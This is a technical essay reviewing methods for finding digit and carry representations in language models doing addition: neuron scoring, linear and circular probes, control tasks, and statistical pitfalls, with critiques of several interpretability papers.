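Scoring every neuron also produces many false positives. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so scoring ten layers for three digit positions gives 430,080 results, and about 21,500 of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 demonstration of this problem. Researchers put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and deliberately didn't correct for the number of brain regions they tested. As a result, they found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

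The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that requires a p-value below about one in 8.6 million, which would take millions of shuffles to reach. Another method needs far fewer shuffles. It shuffles the labels, scores every neuron, and keeps only the highest score from each shuffle. Each neuron's score on the true labels is then compared with the distribution of these highest scores, and 20 shuffles are enough for a test at the 5% level. If hundreds of neurons pass an uncorrected test, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict option that limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons it selects.

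It is also circular to pick neurons by their score and then measure the clustering on the same sums. If 14,336 neurons produced pure noise on 200 sums, half of them with a carry, the 20 neurons whose activations differed most between the two groups would each differ by about half a standard deviation. After flipping signs so that all the differences had the same direction, their average would classify about 87% of the 200 sums correctly, but only 50% of new sums. A plot of the original sums would show two clusters only because of how the neurons were selected.

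Neuroscience had this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on non-independent analyses that produced falsely large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The remedy is to choose neurons on one set of sums and plot them on another, holding out whole digit pairs as for probes. If the analyst also uses shuffled labels, each shuffle has to repeat the selection, because shuffling only after the neurons are chosen compares a selected result with unselected ones.

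### Fisher scores in language models

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) used the single-neuron Fisher ratio to look for neurons that each handle one digit position. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, which reads and writes a three-digit number as a single token, so it must produce all three answer digits at once. They gave the model 1,000 additions without carries and recorded the MLP neurons' activations at the last position of the prompt. They labeled each addition by its pair of operand digits in one column, so 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 share the units label 7 + 1.

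The seven thresholds tried for the score range from 0.4 to 1.0. The digit pair must account for at least 29% of a neuron's variance at the lowest threshold and at least 50% at the highest. Only 55 pairs of units digits avoid a carry, so chance alone would give a score of about 0.06, well below every threshold.

Passing the threshold does not show that a neuron adds, because a neuron that responds to a single operand digit also varies with the digit pair. Baeumel and colleagues found such neurons among the highest scorers, including one that responded when the second operand ended in 2. Other high scorers followed the result, including one that tracked whether it was even and one that responded to results from 900 to 999.

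The selected groups were also large. At the best thresholds, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer belonged to the group for one of the three digit positions. At thresholds of 0.7 and above, the groups for different positions overlapped by less than 2%.

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons behave alike on the same sub-task by comparing their activations for pairs of sums using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In layer 15, the average similarity across the units neurons was 0.84 for sums with the same units pair, compared with 0.72 ± 0.08 for random pairs of sums. The difference is 1.5 standard deviations, so if the similarities are roughly normally distributed, about one random pair in 15 would exceed 0.84. They had also picked these neurons for responding alike to sums with the same digit pair, so the comparison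 adds little unless it uses sums that played no part in the selection.

A chance level also helps in interpreting the overlap between addition and subtraction neurons. Of the 100 neurons in a layer that scored highest for the units digit, 19% were the same for both operations, and Baeumel and colleagues call the two sets largely distinct. Two random sets of 100 from 14,336 neurons would share only 0.7% on average, so the overlap is low in absolute terms but about 27 times the chance level.

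### Swapping the selected neurons

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Baeumel and colleagues tested 200 new pairs of sums without carries, copying the selected neurons' activations in layers 15 to 24 from one sum in each pair into the other. If the units neurons control only the units digit, copying their activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should produce 573.

| Neurons copied (Llama 3 8B, addition) | Threshold | Rise in probability of the intended answer | Answers that changed as intended |
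|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.6 | 30.9 points | 51% |
| Tens | 0.5 | 22.8 points | 33% |
| Hundreds | 0.9 | 45.6 points | 68.5% |

In each case the intended answer gained more than any other mixture of the two sums' digits. The separation is incomplete, since copying the units neurons also added 10.6 points to the probability of an answer with both its tens and units digits from the other sum. In that test the original answer lost 79 points and all the mixtures together gained 49, so about 30 points went to numbers that aren't mixtures of the two sums' digits. The corresponding figure is 26 points for the tens and 25 for the hundreds.

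Baeumel and colleagues reported results at the best threshold for each set of test pairs, which inflates them somewhat. A second set gave similar gains of 30, 23 and 38 points. The effects were smaller in the larger Llama 3 70B, where 15 to 33.5% of answers changed as intended. In OLMo 2 7B, 44 to 54% did. A useful comparison would be to copy the same number of randomly chosen neurons, since replacing a large share of a layer could disturb the answer whatever those neurons do.

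Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately. In one test, they copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, where they don't. If these neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. The probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, rose far more than that of 582. Copying the tens neurons from a sum that carries into the hundreds gave the same pattern. The researchers suggest that separate mechanisms determine the carry.

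The neuron selection could have contributed to this result. None of the 1,000 additions had a carry, so a neuron active only for carries would have shown almost no variation and had little chance of a high score. The tests show that the selected neurons do not pass on the carry, but not which neurons do.

### Scoring neurons by AUROC

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for digit neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a different score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a label such as "the sum ends in 7", the AUROC is the probability that a neuron's value is higher on a random example with the label than on a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the neuron's value is reliably lower for that label.

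The AUROC depends only on the order of the values, not their scale. It can miss a neuron whose activations for one label lie between its activations for other labels. For example, on the first axis of the circle, digit 3 lies above 4, 5 and 6, level with 7, and below the other five digits. Its AUROC is only 0.39, even though the axis distinguishes it from every digit except 7.

Arora and colleagues applied the score to each neuron's attribution instead of its raw activation. Attribution estimates how much a neuron contributes to the model's output scores, and they computed it by multiplying the neuron's activation by a gradient. A neuron that varies with the last digit but has no influence on the output would have a high Fisher ratio on raw activations but an attribution near 0.

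They ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each of the ten possible last digits of the sum, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. They also found many neurons for the tens digit, but with noisier patterns. They suggest that these neurons may be estimating the size of the whole sum instead of computing the digit. They did not score neurons for carries.

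Chance cannot explain scores this high, even after a search through every neuron. With 1,000 sums in a group and 9,000 outside it, an unrelated neuron's AUROC would typically be within about 0.01 of 0.5. A more plausible worry is that the method finds neurons for any regular pattern in the sums. To check this, Arora and colleagues repeated the search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9, most of which have no obvious role in base-10 addition. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The search did find one neuron that separates odd from even sums and one for multiples of 5, but both properties depend only on the last digit.

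## Probes for digits and carries

A probe learns which directions to use and ignores the rest, unlike a silhouette score or whole-vector Fisher ratio. This makes it more sensitive than a plot but easier to overinterpret, because it may calculate a carry from the digits available at a position before the network has done so.

### Training a linear probe

To train a carry probe, an analyst runs many sums through the network, records the activation x at one site, and labels it 1 if the column carries and 0 if it doesn't. The usual probe is logistic regression, which has one weight for each dimension and a bias c. It turns the activation into a probability:

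p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

Training adjusts w and c to lower the average cross-entropy over the training sums. The cross-entropy is −log p for a sum with a carry and −log(1 − p) for a sum without one. The trained probe predicts a carry when w·x + c is above 0, so it divides activation space with a single flat boundary. A digit probe has a weight vector for each of the ten digits and predicts the digit with the highest score. Analysts usually train a separate probe at each layer and report its accuracy on sums left out of the training set.

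In the example of a digit circle with a small carry axis, training puts almost all of the probe's weight on the carry axis, because a point's position on the circle doesn't depend on the carry. The probe is almost always right, even though a plot of the first two principal components shows no carry groups.

Trained language models can behave the same way. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the final layer's activations at the position that predicts the fifth answer digit. With three numbers, the carry-in can be 0, 1 or 2. A plot of the first two principal components, which held 18% of the variance, showed groups by digit but not by carry. A logistic probe on the same activations identified the carry-in with 96.8% accuracy. The carry groups did appear in plots made with UMAP and t-SNE, which are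 designed to keep neighbouring points together rather than preserve variance.

### One number, ten scores or an angle

Researchers use the term "linear probe" for more than one type of probe, and accuracy on digits can depend heavily on which type they use. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* compared four probes on Gemma 2 2B, using 800 three-digit additions. Each probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer from the residual stream at the equals sign. The "linear" probe computed a single number, w·x + c, and rounded it to the nearest whole number. Its accuracy was low in all 26 layers. A logistic probe with one score for each of the ten digits, a circular probe and an MLP with 512 hidden neurons all reached about 92% in the last layers.

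The logistic probe's scores are just as linear as the output of the probe that failed. What differs is how the two handle a circle. If digit t is at an angle of 36t degrees, the best single-number fit by least squares is

4.5 − cos(36t°) − 3.08 sin(36t°)

This gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, 1.3 for 2 and 7.7 for 7. The rounded predictions are right for about one digit in ten, which is no better than guessing. The logistic probe can point each of its ten weight vectors at a different digit. The score for digit k is then cos(36(t − k)°), which is highest when k equals t, so the probe gets every digit right. A single-number probe can therefore fail even when the digit is present and linear scores can recover it.

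A circular probe tests whether activations can be projected onto a circle with the digits in the right order. Levy and Geva fitted a matrix that maps the activation to a plane, minimising the squared distance to the digit's place on the circle, and then read off the digit from the angle. Only the last step is non-linear. A logistic probe would work equally well if the ten digits formed clusters in random places, so the circular probe's success in Gemma, with a fifth as many weight vectors, is better evidence of a circular code.

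Levy and Geva trained their probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to 999, so about half of the test numbers were tokens the probes had never seen. Memorising tokens therefore can't explain the result of just over 90% in base 10. Base 5 came second, with every digit right for 67% of numbers in Llama and 72% in Mistral 7B. Some success in base 5 is expected, because the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit. These probes read numbers given to the model as input, so they show how it stores digits but not how it adds them.

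### A carry can be readable before the network computes it

The following derivation does not come from a published paper, but a reader can check it by hand. Suppose an activation is a sum of separate vectors, one for each digit the network has read:

x = uₐ + v_b + vectors for the digits in other columns

Here a and b are the two digits in one column. An attention head that gives fixed weights to the operand positions produces activations like this. No component has yet computed anything that depends on a and b together.

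As with the random embeddings of an untrained network, if all these vectors are linearly independent, there is a direction w for which w·x = a + b, whatever the digits in the other columns. A cut at 9.5 then separates the pairs that carry. Training finds such a direction easily. A least-squares probe fitted to all 100 digit pairs, with a target of 1 for a carry and 0 otherwise, predicts

(a + b)/10 − 0.45

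The probe's output is 0.45 for digit pairs that sum to 9 and 0.55 for pairs that sum to 10, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every pair correctly. A carry probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy even if the network has only put both digits into the same activation vector.

The derivation fails if the digits' vectors span too few dimensions. For the probe to classify every pair correctly, each digit has to lie further along the probe's direction than the digit before it, and no direction orders all ten digits this way if they lie on a circle. If both operands use the same circle and the network adds their positions, 0 + 5 and 4 + 9 both land exactly at the centre, so no probe of any kind could tell them apart, even though only 4 + 9 carries.

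The argument extends to cascades if the digits of different columns have separate vectors. The resolved carry out of the hundreds column is 1 when

100(D₂ + D′₂) + 10(D₁ + D′₁) + (D₀ + D′₀) ≥ 1000

The left side is the whole sum, which is still a linear function of the digits, but the margin shrinks as columns are added. In a single column, the totals 9 and 10 are one step apart in a range of 18, or 5.6% of the range. For three columns, 444 + 555 = 999 and 444 + 556 = 1000 are one step apart in a range of 1,998, or 0.05%. For five columns, the margin is 0.0005%. A little noise in the activations is enough to make the longest cascades unreadable in this way.

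Because cascades are rare, overall accuracy would hardly reveal that failure. A probe for the same carry that ignored the units and predicted no carry when the hundreds digits and the tens digits each sum to 9 would be right for 99.55% of random sums. But it would miss every carry that passes from the units through both columns.

### Why the local sum digit is different

A linear probe cannot perfectly read the last digit of a + b from separate vectors for the digits a and b. Such a probe gives each possible last digit k a score of the form fₖ(a) + gₖ(b). Suppose the correct digit always scores highest. In the ten pairs whose sum ends in 3, each value of a and each value of b appears once. The scores for 3 over these pairs therefore add up to F₃, the sum of all ten values of f₃ and all ten values of g₃. The scores for 8 over the same pairs add up to F₈, defined the same way. Since 3 scores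 highest on each of these pairs, F₃ must be larger than F₈. But the same argument for the ten pairs whose sum ends in 8 shows that F₈ is larger than F₃, which is a contradiction.

A version of the argument with four pairs shows that such a probe can be at most 75% accurate. The pairs 2 + 1 and 7 + 6 have the local sum digit 3, and 2 + 6 and 7 + 1 have 8. Both sets use 2 and 7 as first digits and 1 and 6 as second digits, so the score for 3 minus the score for 8 has the same total over each set. To classify all four pairs correctly, this difference would have to be positive for both pairs in the first set and negative for both in the second, so the probe gets at least one pair wrong. All 100 pairs divide into 25 groups like this, so it gets at least 25 wrong. Scores that depend only on a + b can reach the 75% limit by getting the totals from 5 to 14 right.

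In practice, a logistic probe would do much worse. When all 100 digit pairs are equally common, neither digit alone gives any information about the local sum digit, and the probe minimizes cross-entropy by giving all ten answers the same probability, which makes its accuracy 10%. High linear-probe accuracy on the local sum digit is therefore evidence of a non-linear step before the recording site, but the same accuracy on the carry is not.

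### Cover's count

A non-linear step need not be a useful one. Cover and Efron state a theorem about how many ways a flat boundary through the origin can divide N points in d dimensions. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d − 1)]

where the terms in brackets are binomial coefficients. When N is no larger than d, this equals 2^N, the total number of ways to label the points. If each of the 100 digit pairs has its own activation in general position in a 128-dimensional space, a linear probe can therefore separate them perfectly by carry, by whether a × b is even, or by coin flips. The probe can also fit any set of ten classes, including the local sum digits.

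This is consistent with the 75% limit, because sums of separate digit vectors are not in general position. With ten vectors for each operand, all 100 sums lie in a space of at most 18 dimensions. An MLP block with random weights can map them to points that span more dimensions. A probe can then fit the local sum digit of every pair, even though the network has learned nothing about addition.

The same count shows when a perfect fit to the training set is meaningless. The lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give an approximation for large numbers of points, which implies that in 128 dimensions a flat boundary can produce almost every labelling of 200 points, half of the labellings of 256, and about 0.5% of those of 300. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it can produce half of the labellings of 8,192 examples. Most arithmetic probes use far fewer examples than that, so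 only their accuracy on new examples is informative.

### Control tasks

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews a growing literature on how to distinguish what a network represents from what a probe has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that only the probe could have learned. One of their real tasks was identifying parts of speech. Its control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy.

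To check a carry probe, the analyst can randomly label 45 of the 100 digit pairs "carry" and the rest "no carry", keeping each pair's label the same in every sum. If every pair had its own unrelated random vector in 128 dimensions, the probe would score 100% on both the real carries and the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be 0. With separate digit vectors, a least-squares probe would score 100% on the real carries but only about 69% on the random labels, a selectivity of 31 points.

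High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe has memorised its answers, but it does not show whether the network has done any arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. In the second case, the carry is indeed readable from the digit vectors, but no component has computed it.

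*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. This objection also applies to digit pairs, since a probe has to memorise a table of 100 entries to predict the random labels but can predict the carry by applying a threshold to the sum of the two digits.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that prompts the language model scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe tested, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations can't contain the information a random task requires. In arithmetic, any activation that identifies both digits contains enough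 information to determine any labelling of the digit pairs, including a random one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number reflects how hard the probe is to learn as well as its errors, so a simple rule takes fewer bits than a memorised table even if both reach 100% accuracy.

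A control can also target a known confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Copying states from earlier positions recovers it more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

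The equivalent for a resolved carry is to shuffle the labels among sums with the same digit pair in the column. This changes labels only where the column sums to 9, because every other digit pair determines the carry-out by itself. If a probe does no better on those columns with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it has decoded no information about cascades.

### Untrained networks and held-out pairs

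Holding out whole digit pairs guards against memorisation, but the probe could still compute the carry itself from separate digits. If the training set contains most pairs, the probe can learn each digit's position along w and will usually classify an unseen pair correctly. The table shows the expected scores of a logistic probe on two kinds of activation from a network that has computed nothing.

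| Activations | Carry-out, same pairs in training and test | Carry-out, new pairs | Local sum digit, same pairs | Local sum digit, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate digit vectors | 100% | close to 100% | 10% (75% at best for any linear scores) | 10% or less |
| Unrelated random vector for each pair | 100% | about 50% | 100% | about 10% |

High accuracy on the local sum digit of new pairs is the only result that neither kind of activation explains. The analyst should still run the same probe on a network that keeps its trained embeddings but has random weights in later layers. If the trained embeddings already arrange the digits in a circle, a random non-linear layer may be enough to make the local sum digit readable, because the cosine of the sum of two angles is built from products of their sines and cosines.

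A fully untrained network is a useful baseline for carry probes. With random weights, its attention is usually spread fairly evenly over the input. If attention were exactly uniform and each digit had the same embedding in every position, the average would show which digits were in the question but not which columns they came from. Any accuracy a carry probe reaches on the untrained network shows how much information about columns the architecture provides without training.

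### Carry probes that reach 100%

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, probed Llama 3 8B Instruct at the last token of prompts like "Calculate: 347 + 285 = ". For each of the three columns, Yan built a set of 1,000 three-digit additions, half of them with a carry in that column, and trained a linear probe on 80% of them at each of the 32 layers. Accuracy, averaged over five random splits, started to climb around layer 14 and was close to 100% for all three columns by layer 19.

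These probes learned something that holds for new sums. With 800 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, they could have fitted any labels, but probes that had only memorized their training labels would have scored about 50% on the test sets. However, Yan reports no control task, untrained baseline or held-out digit pairs. By the derivation above, the rise between layers 14 and 19 could mark where the network computes the carries, or where the operands' digits reach the last token in a form that a linear probe can add.

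In another experiment in the paper, Yan trained probes to tell a + b from b + a, where a is the larger number. By layer 14, probes trained on two-digit numbers worked almost perfectly on four-digit ones. So before the carry probes peak, at least a rough comparison of the operands is available at the last token. But that comparison mostly depends on the leading digits, so it doesn't show that the units digits had reached that token. Probing for each operand digit there would settle the matter. If all six digits were readable well before the carries, their arrival alone could not explain the rise in the carry probes' accuracy.

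Yan also found that probes could identify the exact sum within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, by about layer 19, while probes for the separate digits of the answer became reliable only after about layer 28. A linear probe can identify a sum within a narrow range from a representation of its size, but reading the units digit over the full range requires a representation that wraps around at 10. The order is consistent with the network representing a rough or exact total first and extracting digits later. This support is weak because the hundreds digit needs no wrapping when the sum is below 1000, and the digit probes had far fewer examples for each answer. Yan calls all of this evidence correlational.

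### Can the probe do the addition itself?

The probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* recovered the first digit of the correct sum from Gemma's deepest layers with over 90% accuracy, on a set of additions that the model got wrong half the time. Either the activations contained the correct answer, or the probes had learned to add the operands.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers trained MLP probes at layer 5 to read the operands. The probes identified five of the six digits with at least 95% accuracy and the other with 88%. Yet probes for the sum did poorly in the early layers. The researchers argue that if these probes could add, they should have succeeded as soon as the operands were readable. They conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the answer that is already in the deeper layers.

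The check makes it less likely that the probes do some of the addition themselves, but does not rule it out. The probes for the sum had only 560 training examples, which may be too few to learn three-digit addition from scratch but enough to finish a sum that the network has partly computed. The hundreds digit is also easier to predict than it appears, because for a sum below 1000 it depends only on which block of 100 the sum falls in. A probe can therefore read it from the sum's size using ten linear scores.

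The failure of the single-number probe is evidence against that explanation in this case. If the size of the sum lay along one direction, that probe could have predicted the hundreds digit by rounding. It failed where the circular probe succeeded, which suggests that the deep layers represent the digit itself on a circle.

### Carry potential

Wen and colleagues trained logistic probes for several labels at the same site in Qwen3-4B, with a balanced dataset for each.

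| Label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Local sum digit | 98.6% |
| Carry-in | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

The 98.6% for the local sum digit is far above the 75% that separate digit vectors allow. The same limit holds for three numbers, since one can fix the third digit and apply the argument to the other two. So the model applied a non-linear step before the final layer. It may not have calculated the local sum digit separately, because the final layer also holds the digit the model is about to write, and subtracting the carry-in from that digit gives the local sum digit. A linear probe can do most of this subtraction itself.

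Wen and colleagues use "carry potential" for the sum of the column totals to the right of a given column, each divided by the appropriate power of ten. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry-in of 1. The derivation for cascades uses the same place-weighted sum on a different scale.

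They propose that the model estimates this number with random noise and then rounds down. Errors should then cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, and they do. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 fits the error rates best and explains 80% of their variation. The fitted standard deviation rises to 0.12 for additions of four numbers and 0.25 for additions of five.

When adding two numbers, this mechanism would fail on long carry cascades. The potential is 0.999 for 444 + 555 and exactly 1 for 444 + 556, so with noise of 0.05 the model would get the leading carry wrong about half the time in both cases. Small models that handle cascades accurately must therefore do something more precise. Wen and colleagues examined one of Quirke and colleagues' addition models at two stages of training. Before the model had fully converged, continuous bridges connected its digit groups,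 and it made errors when the potential was near a whole number. After convergence, the groups were more isolated.

They also trained MLP probes at every layer. Probe accuracy for digits stayed near chance until layer 24, where the digits and the carry potential suddenly became readable together. Accuracy rose most sharply in the attention outputs, and the MLP blocks mostly followed. Since attention moves information between positions, this is consistent with the digits, or carries computed at other positions, arriving at that layer.

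In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced the model's digits with ones computed from a probed local sum digit and a probed carry, which gave 86.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 96.0% with the true carry and the probed local sum digit, but only to 90.5% with the true local sum and the probed carry. The carry is therefore the less reliable part, at least as far as probes can read it.

Finally, they moved final-layer activations along the line from the average for "answer 4, carry 1" to the average for "answer 5, carry 2". In four examples, the output switched between 4 and 5, and the examples closest to the boundary needed the smallest move. This is weak evidence that the model uses a carry direction. The two averages also differ in the answer digit, and moving a final-layer activation towards the typical activation for 5 should favour 5 whatever role the carry plays.

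### Carry probes that barely beat guessing

Dalton obtained much lower scores in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on two-, four- and six-digit additions. The study compared the model after supervised fine-tuning with the final version, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. It trained 7,744 logistic probes with a penalty on large weights, one for each combination of layer, column, label and location.

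| Label and location | Always guessing the commonest label | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-in, end of prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry-out, end of prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Carry-in, two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Carry-out, two-thirds through the reasoning | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Answer digit, end of prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |

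These figures are averages over layers and columns, and accuracy varied little from layer to layer, whereas in Yan's study it rose to almost 100%. One likely reason is that Yan's model had to give the answer next, while Dalton's had been asked to reason step by step and could put off computing the carries until it wrote them down.

The number of examples may matter even more. The probes had 192 training problems for the fine-tuned model and 125 for the final model, because many of the final model's longer answers never ended. Only 17 of those 125 had six digits, and only six-digit problems have digits in the two leftmost columns. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit so few examples in many ways, most of which won't work on new examples. A probe could therefore easily score only 70% on a carry that is perfectly readable in principle.

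The answer-digit probes scored below the baseline of always guessing the most common digit. This doesn't prove that the activations hold no information about the answer, because Dalton weighted the training examples so that each digit counted equally, which discourages the probes from favouring the most common digit.

Dalton then tested whether the carry-in probe's direction affects the output. For 73 problems that both versions solved, Dalton moved an activation at one token in layer 16 or 24 along this direction to the average position for the opposite carry. If the model used this direction, the answer with the changed carry should have become more likely. Compared with equally large moves in random perpendicular directions, the average effect on the log probability was 0.004 in the fine-tuned model and −0.002 in the final one, and neither differed reliably from 0. Dalton notes that this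 test would miss a carry spread over several tokens or layers. The probe's direction may also be far from any direction the model does use, because the probe was trained on fewer than 200 examples and is right about 70% of the time.

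## What weak clustering does and does not show

When activations don't cluster by digit or carry, the network may not compute that digit or carry. But clustering can also be weak for other reasons in a network that does compute it, and an analyst can test each of these explanations.

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | A related label groups the same activations well, for example the resolved carry where the simple carry failed |
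| Wrong layer or position | The score rises at another site, or patching shows that the answer depends on another site |
| Little variance | A linear probe succeeds on new sums although the silhouette is near 0 |
| Circular code | A circular probe recovers the value, although a single-number probe or a split into odd and even does not |
| Code spread over many neurons | Each neuron scores poorly, but a probe on all of them together succeeds |
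| Many partial rules | Neurons respond to ranges, remainders or digit patterns, and switching off the ones that fit a sum spoils the answer to that sum |
| No such computation | All these checks come out negative, and another mechanism explains the answers |

Small signals are easy to miss because many measures mostly reflect the largest sources of variance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the principal components of a network's activations, starting with the smallest, and compared the remainder with the original. CKA, a measure of similarity between sets of activations, responded only when the deletions reached the largest components. In the example of a digit circle with a small carry axis, such a measure would miss the carry.

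Llama 3 8B encodes the digits of a sum across many neurons. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, gave the model additions with answers below 1000 and selected the 320 MLP neurons with the largest effect on the answer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero made no difference. They then checked whether each neuron's highest activations coincided with a particular digit in the units, tens or hundreds place of the answer. Only 66 of the 320 matched any digit, yet a linear classifier on all 320 activations identified the digits with over 90% accuracy.

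The model also used this information. To change the units digit of an answer, Du and colleagues set the 50 most important neurons for the old digit to zero and set the 50 most important for the new digit to their average values for that digit. The answer changed as intended in 81.4% of cases for the units digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. Changing to a nearby digit tended to work better than changing to one 4 or 5 away. They suggest this may be due to a helical layout of numbers.

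### When a null result counts

A null result is informative only if the same analysis would have found the carry had it been there. That first requires enough examples. An analyst needs about 194 test sums to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a probe with a true accuracy of 60% from guessing at 50%, at the 5% significance level. This is easy for ordinary carries but much harder for cascades, because three given columns all sum to 9 in only one random sum in 1,000. The analyst would have to draw about 194,000 random sums or build the test set on purpose. The training set also has to be large enough, and the one used for Dalton's carry probes was probably too small.

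A positive control is a case where the analysis should succeed. For example, it should be able to read an operand digit from the activations at that digit's position, and if it can't, something is wrong with the method. In a stricter control, the analyst adds the same small vector to the recorded activations of every sum with a carry, then shrinks the vector until the analysis no longer detects it. This gives the smallest carry signal of that form that the analysis could have detected at that site.

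The analyst should also try several forms of probe, since a single-number probe can miss a digit that a circular probe reads easily.

Finally, an intervention at the site should have no effect. If the analyst replaces the whole activation with one from a sum that differs only in the carry, and the answer never changes to match the new carry, either later layers don't use a carry from this site or another copy of the carry outweighs it. Even a well-supported null result therefore applies to only one site. To conclude that a network has no carry sub-task anywhere, the analyst would have to test every route to the answer or show that a different mechanism produces the answer.

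### ListOps models that add without clear clusters

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to add but showed little clustering. Clustering here means grouping numbers by a shared property, such as being odd or even. The task was ListOps, a set of nested problems such as max(3, min(7, 4, 9)), extended with sums and products modulo n. Arithmetic modulo n keeps only the remainder after division by n, so 15 + 9 is 4 modulo 20. Each number is a single token, so there are no digit columns or carries.

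Both and colleagues trained models that apply one transformer block four times and solve the innermost operation first, writing out each step. They varied the size of the models to find the smallest that could learn each task. Addition needed some of the largest models. When the training data also included multiplication, models about 3.6 times smaller could learn addition, but only if the modulus was not prime.

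To see why, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of number embeddings in each model, which gives an n × n table whatever the model's size. They averaged these tables over all models with more than 90% accuracy and applied principal component analysis to the result. They also defined a separation score for each candidate divisor d. To compute it, they grouped the numbers by their remainder after division by d, found the centre of each group in the top components, and compared the distance between centres with the spread inside the groups.

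The main text divides that distance by the standard deviation within groups, but a figure caption divides it by the variance. An appendix also describes the score in terms of standard deviations. If two centres are 0.4 apart and the standard deviation is 0.2, the score is 2 by the text and 10 by the caption. Doubling every coordinate leaves the first score at 2 but halves the second to 5, so only the text's version allows a fair comparison between models whose components differ in scale.

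Models trained on multiplication modulo 42 had clear clusters for remainders after division by 2, 3 and 6, all divisors of 42. Those trained on multiplication modulo 45 had clusters for remainders after division by 3 and 5. Models trained on both operations had similar clusters. No model trained modulo 43, which is prime, clustered strongly.

Addition-only models showed weak clustering, even though the analysis included only models that had learned the task. However, according to one caption, addition-only models modulo 26 roughly separated odd from even numbers. According to an appendix, some addition-only models also had strong signals, but these signals did not carry over to joint training.

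### Memorised tables and transferred weights

Both and colleagues conclude that multiplication, maximum and median teach a model number properties that make addition easier. They also suggest that models trained only on addition may memorise the addition table. To test this, they replaced the modulo-26 addition table with a symmetric table with shuffled results. Models needed slightly fewer parameters to learn the shuffled table than to learn real addition. If addition-only models exploited the regularity of addition, real addition should have been easier.

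Adding maximum and median to the training data helps with real addition but made the shuffled table harder to learn. The best accuracy on the shuffled table is given as 60% in the main text and about 20% in a caption. Either figure is consistent with the idea that these tasks produce embeddings suited to ordinary numbers.

The accuracy test does not rule out memorisation. Each test problem contains a sequence of three numbers that never occurs in training, but the researchers excluded only 100 of 1,000 such sequences, so nearly every pair of numbers still occurs in training. A model could pass by looking up two memorised sums in a row.

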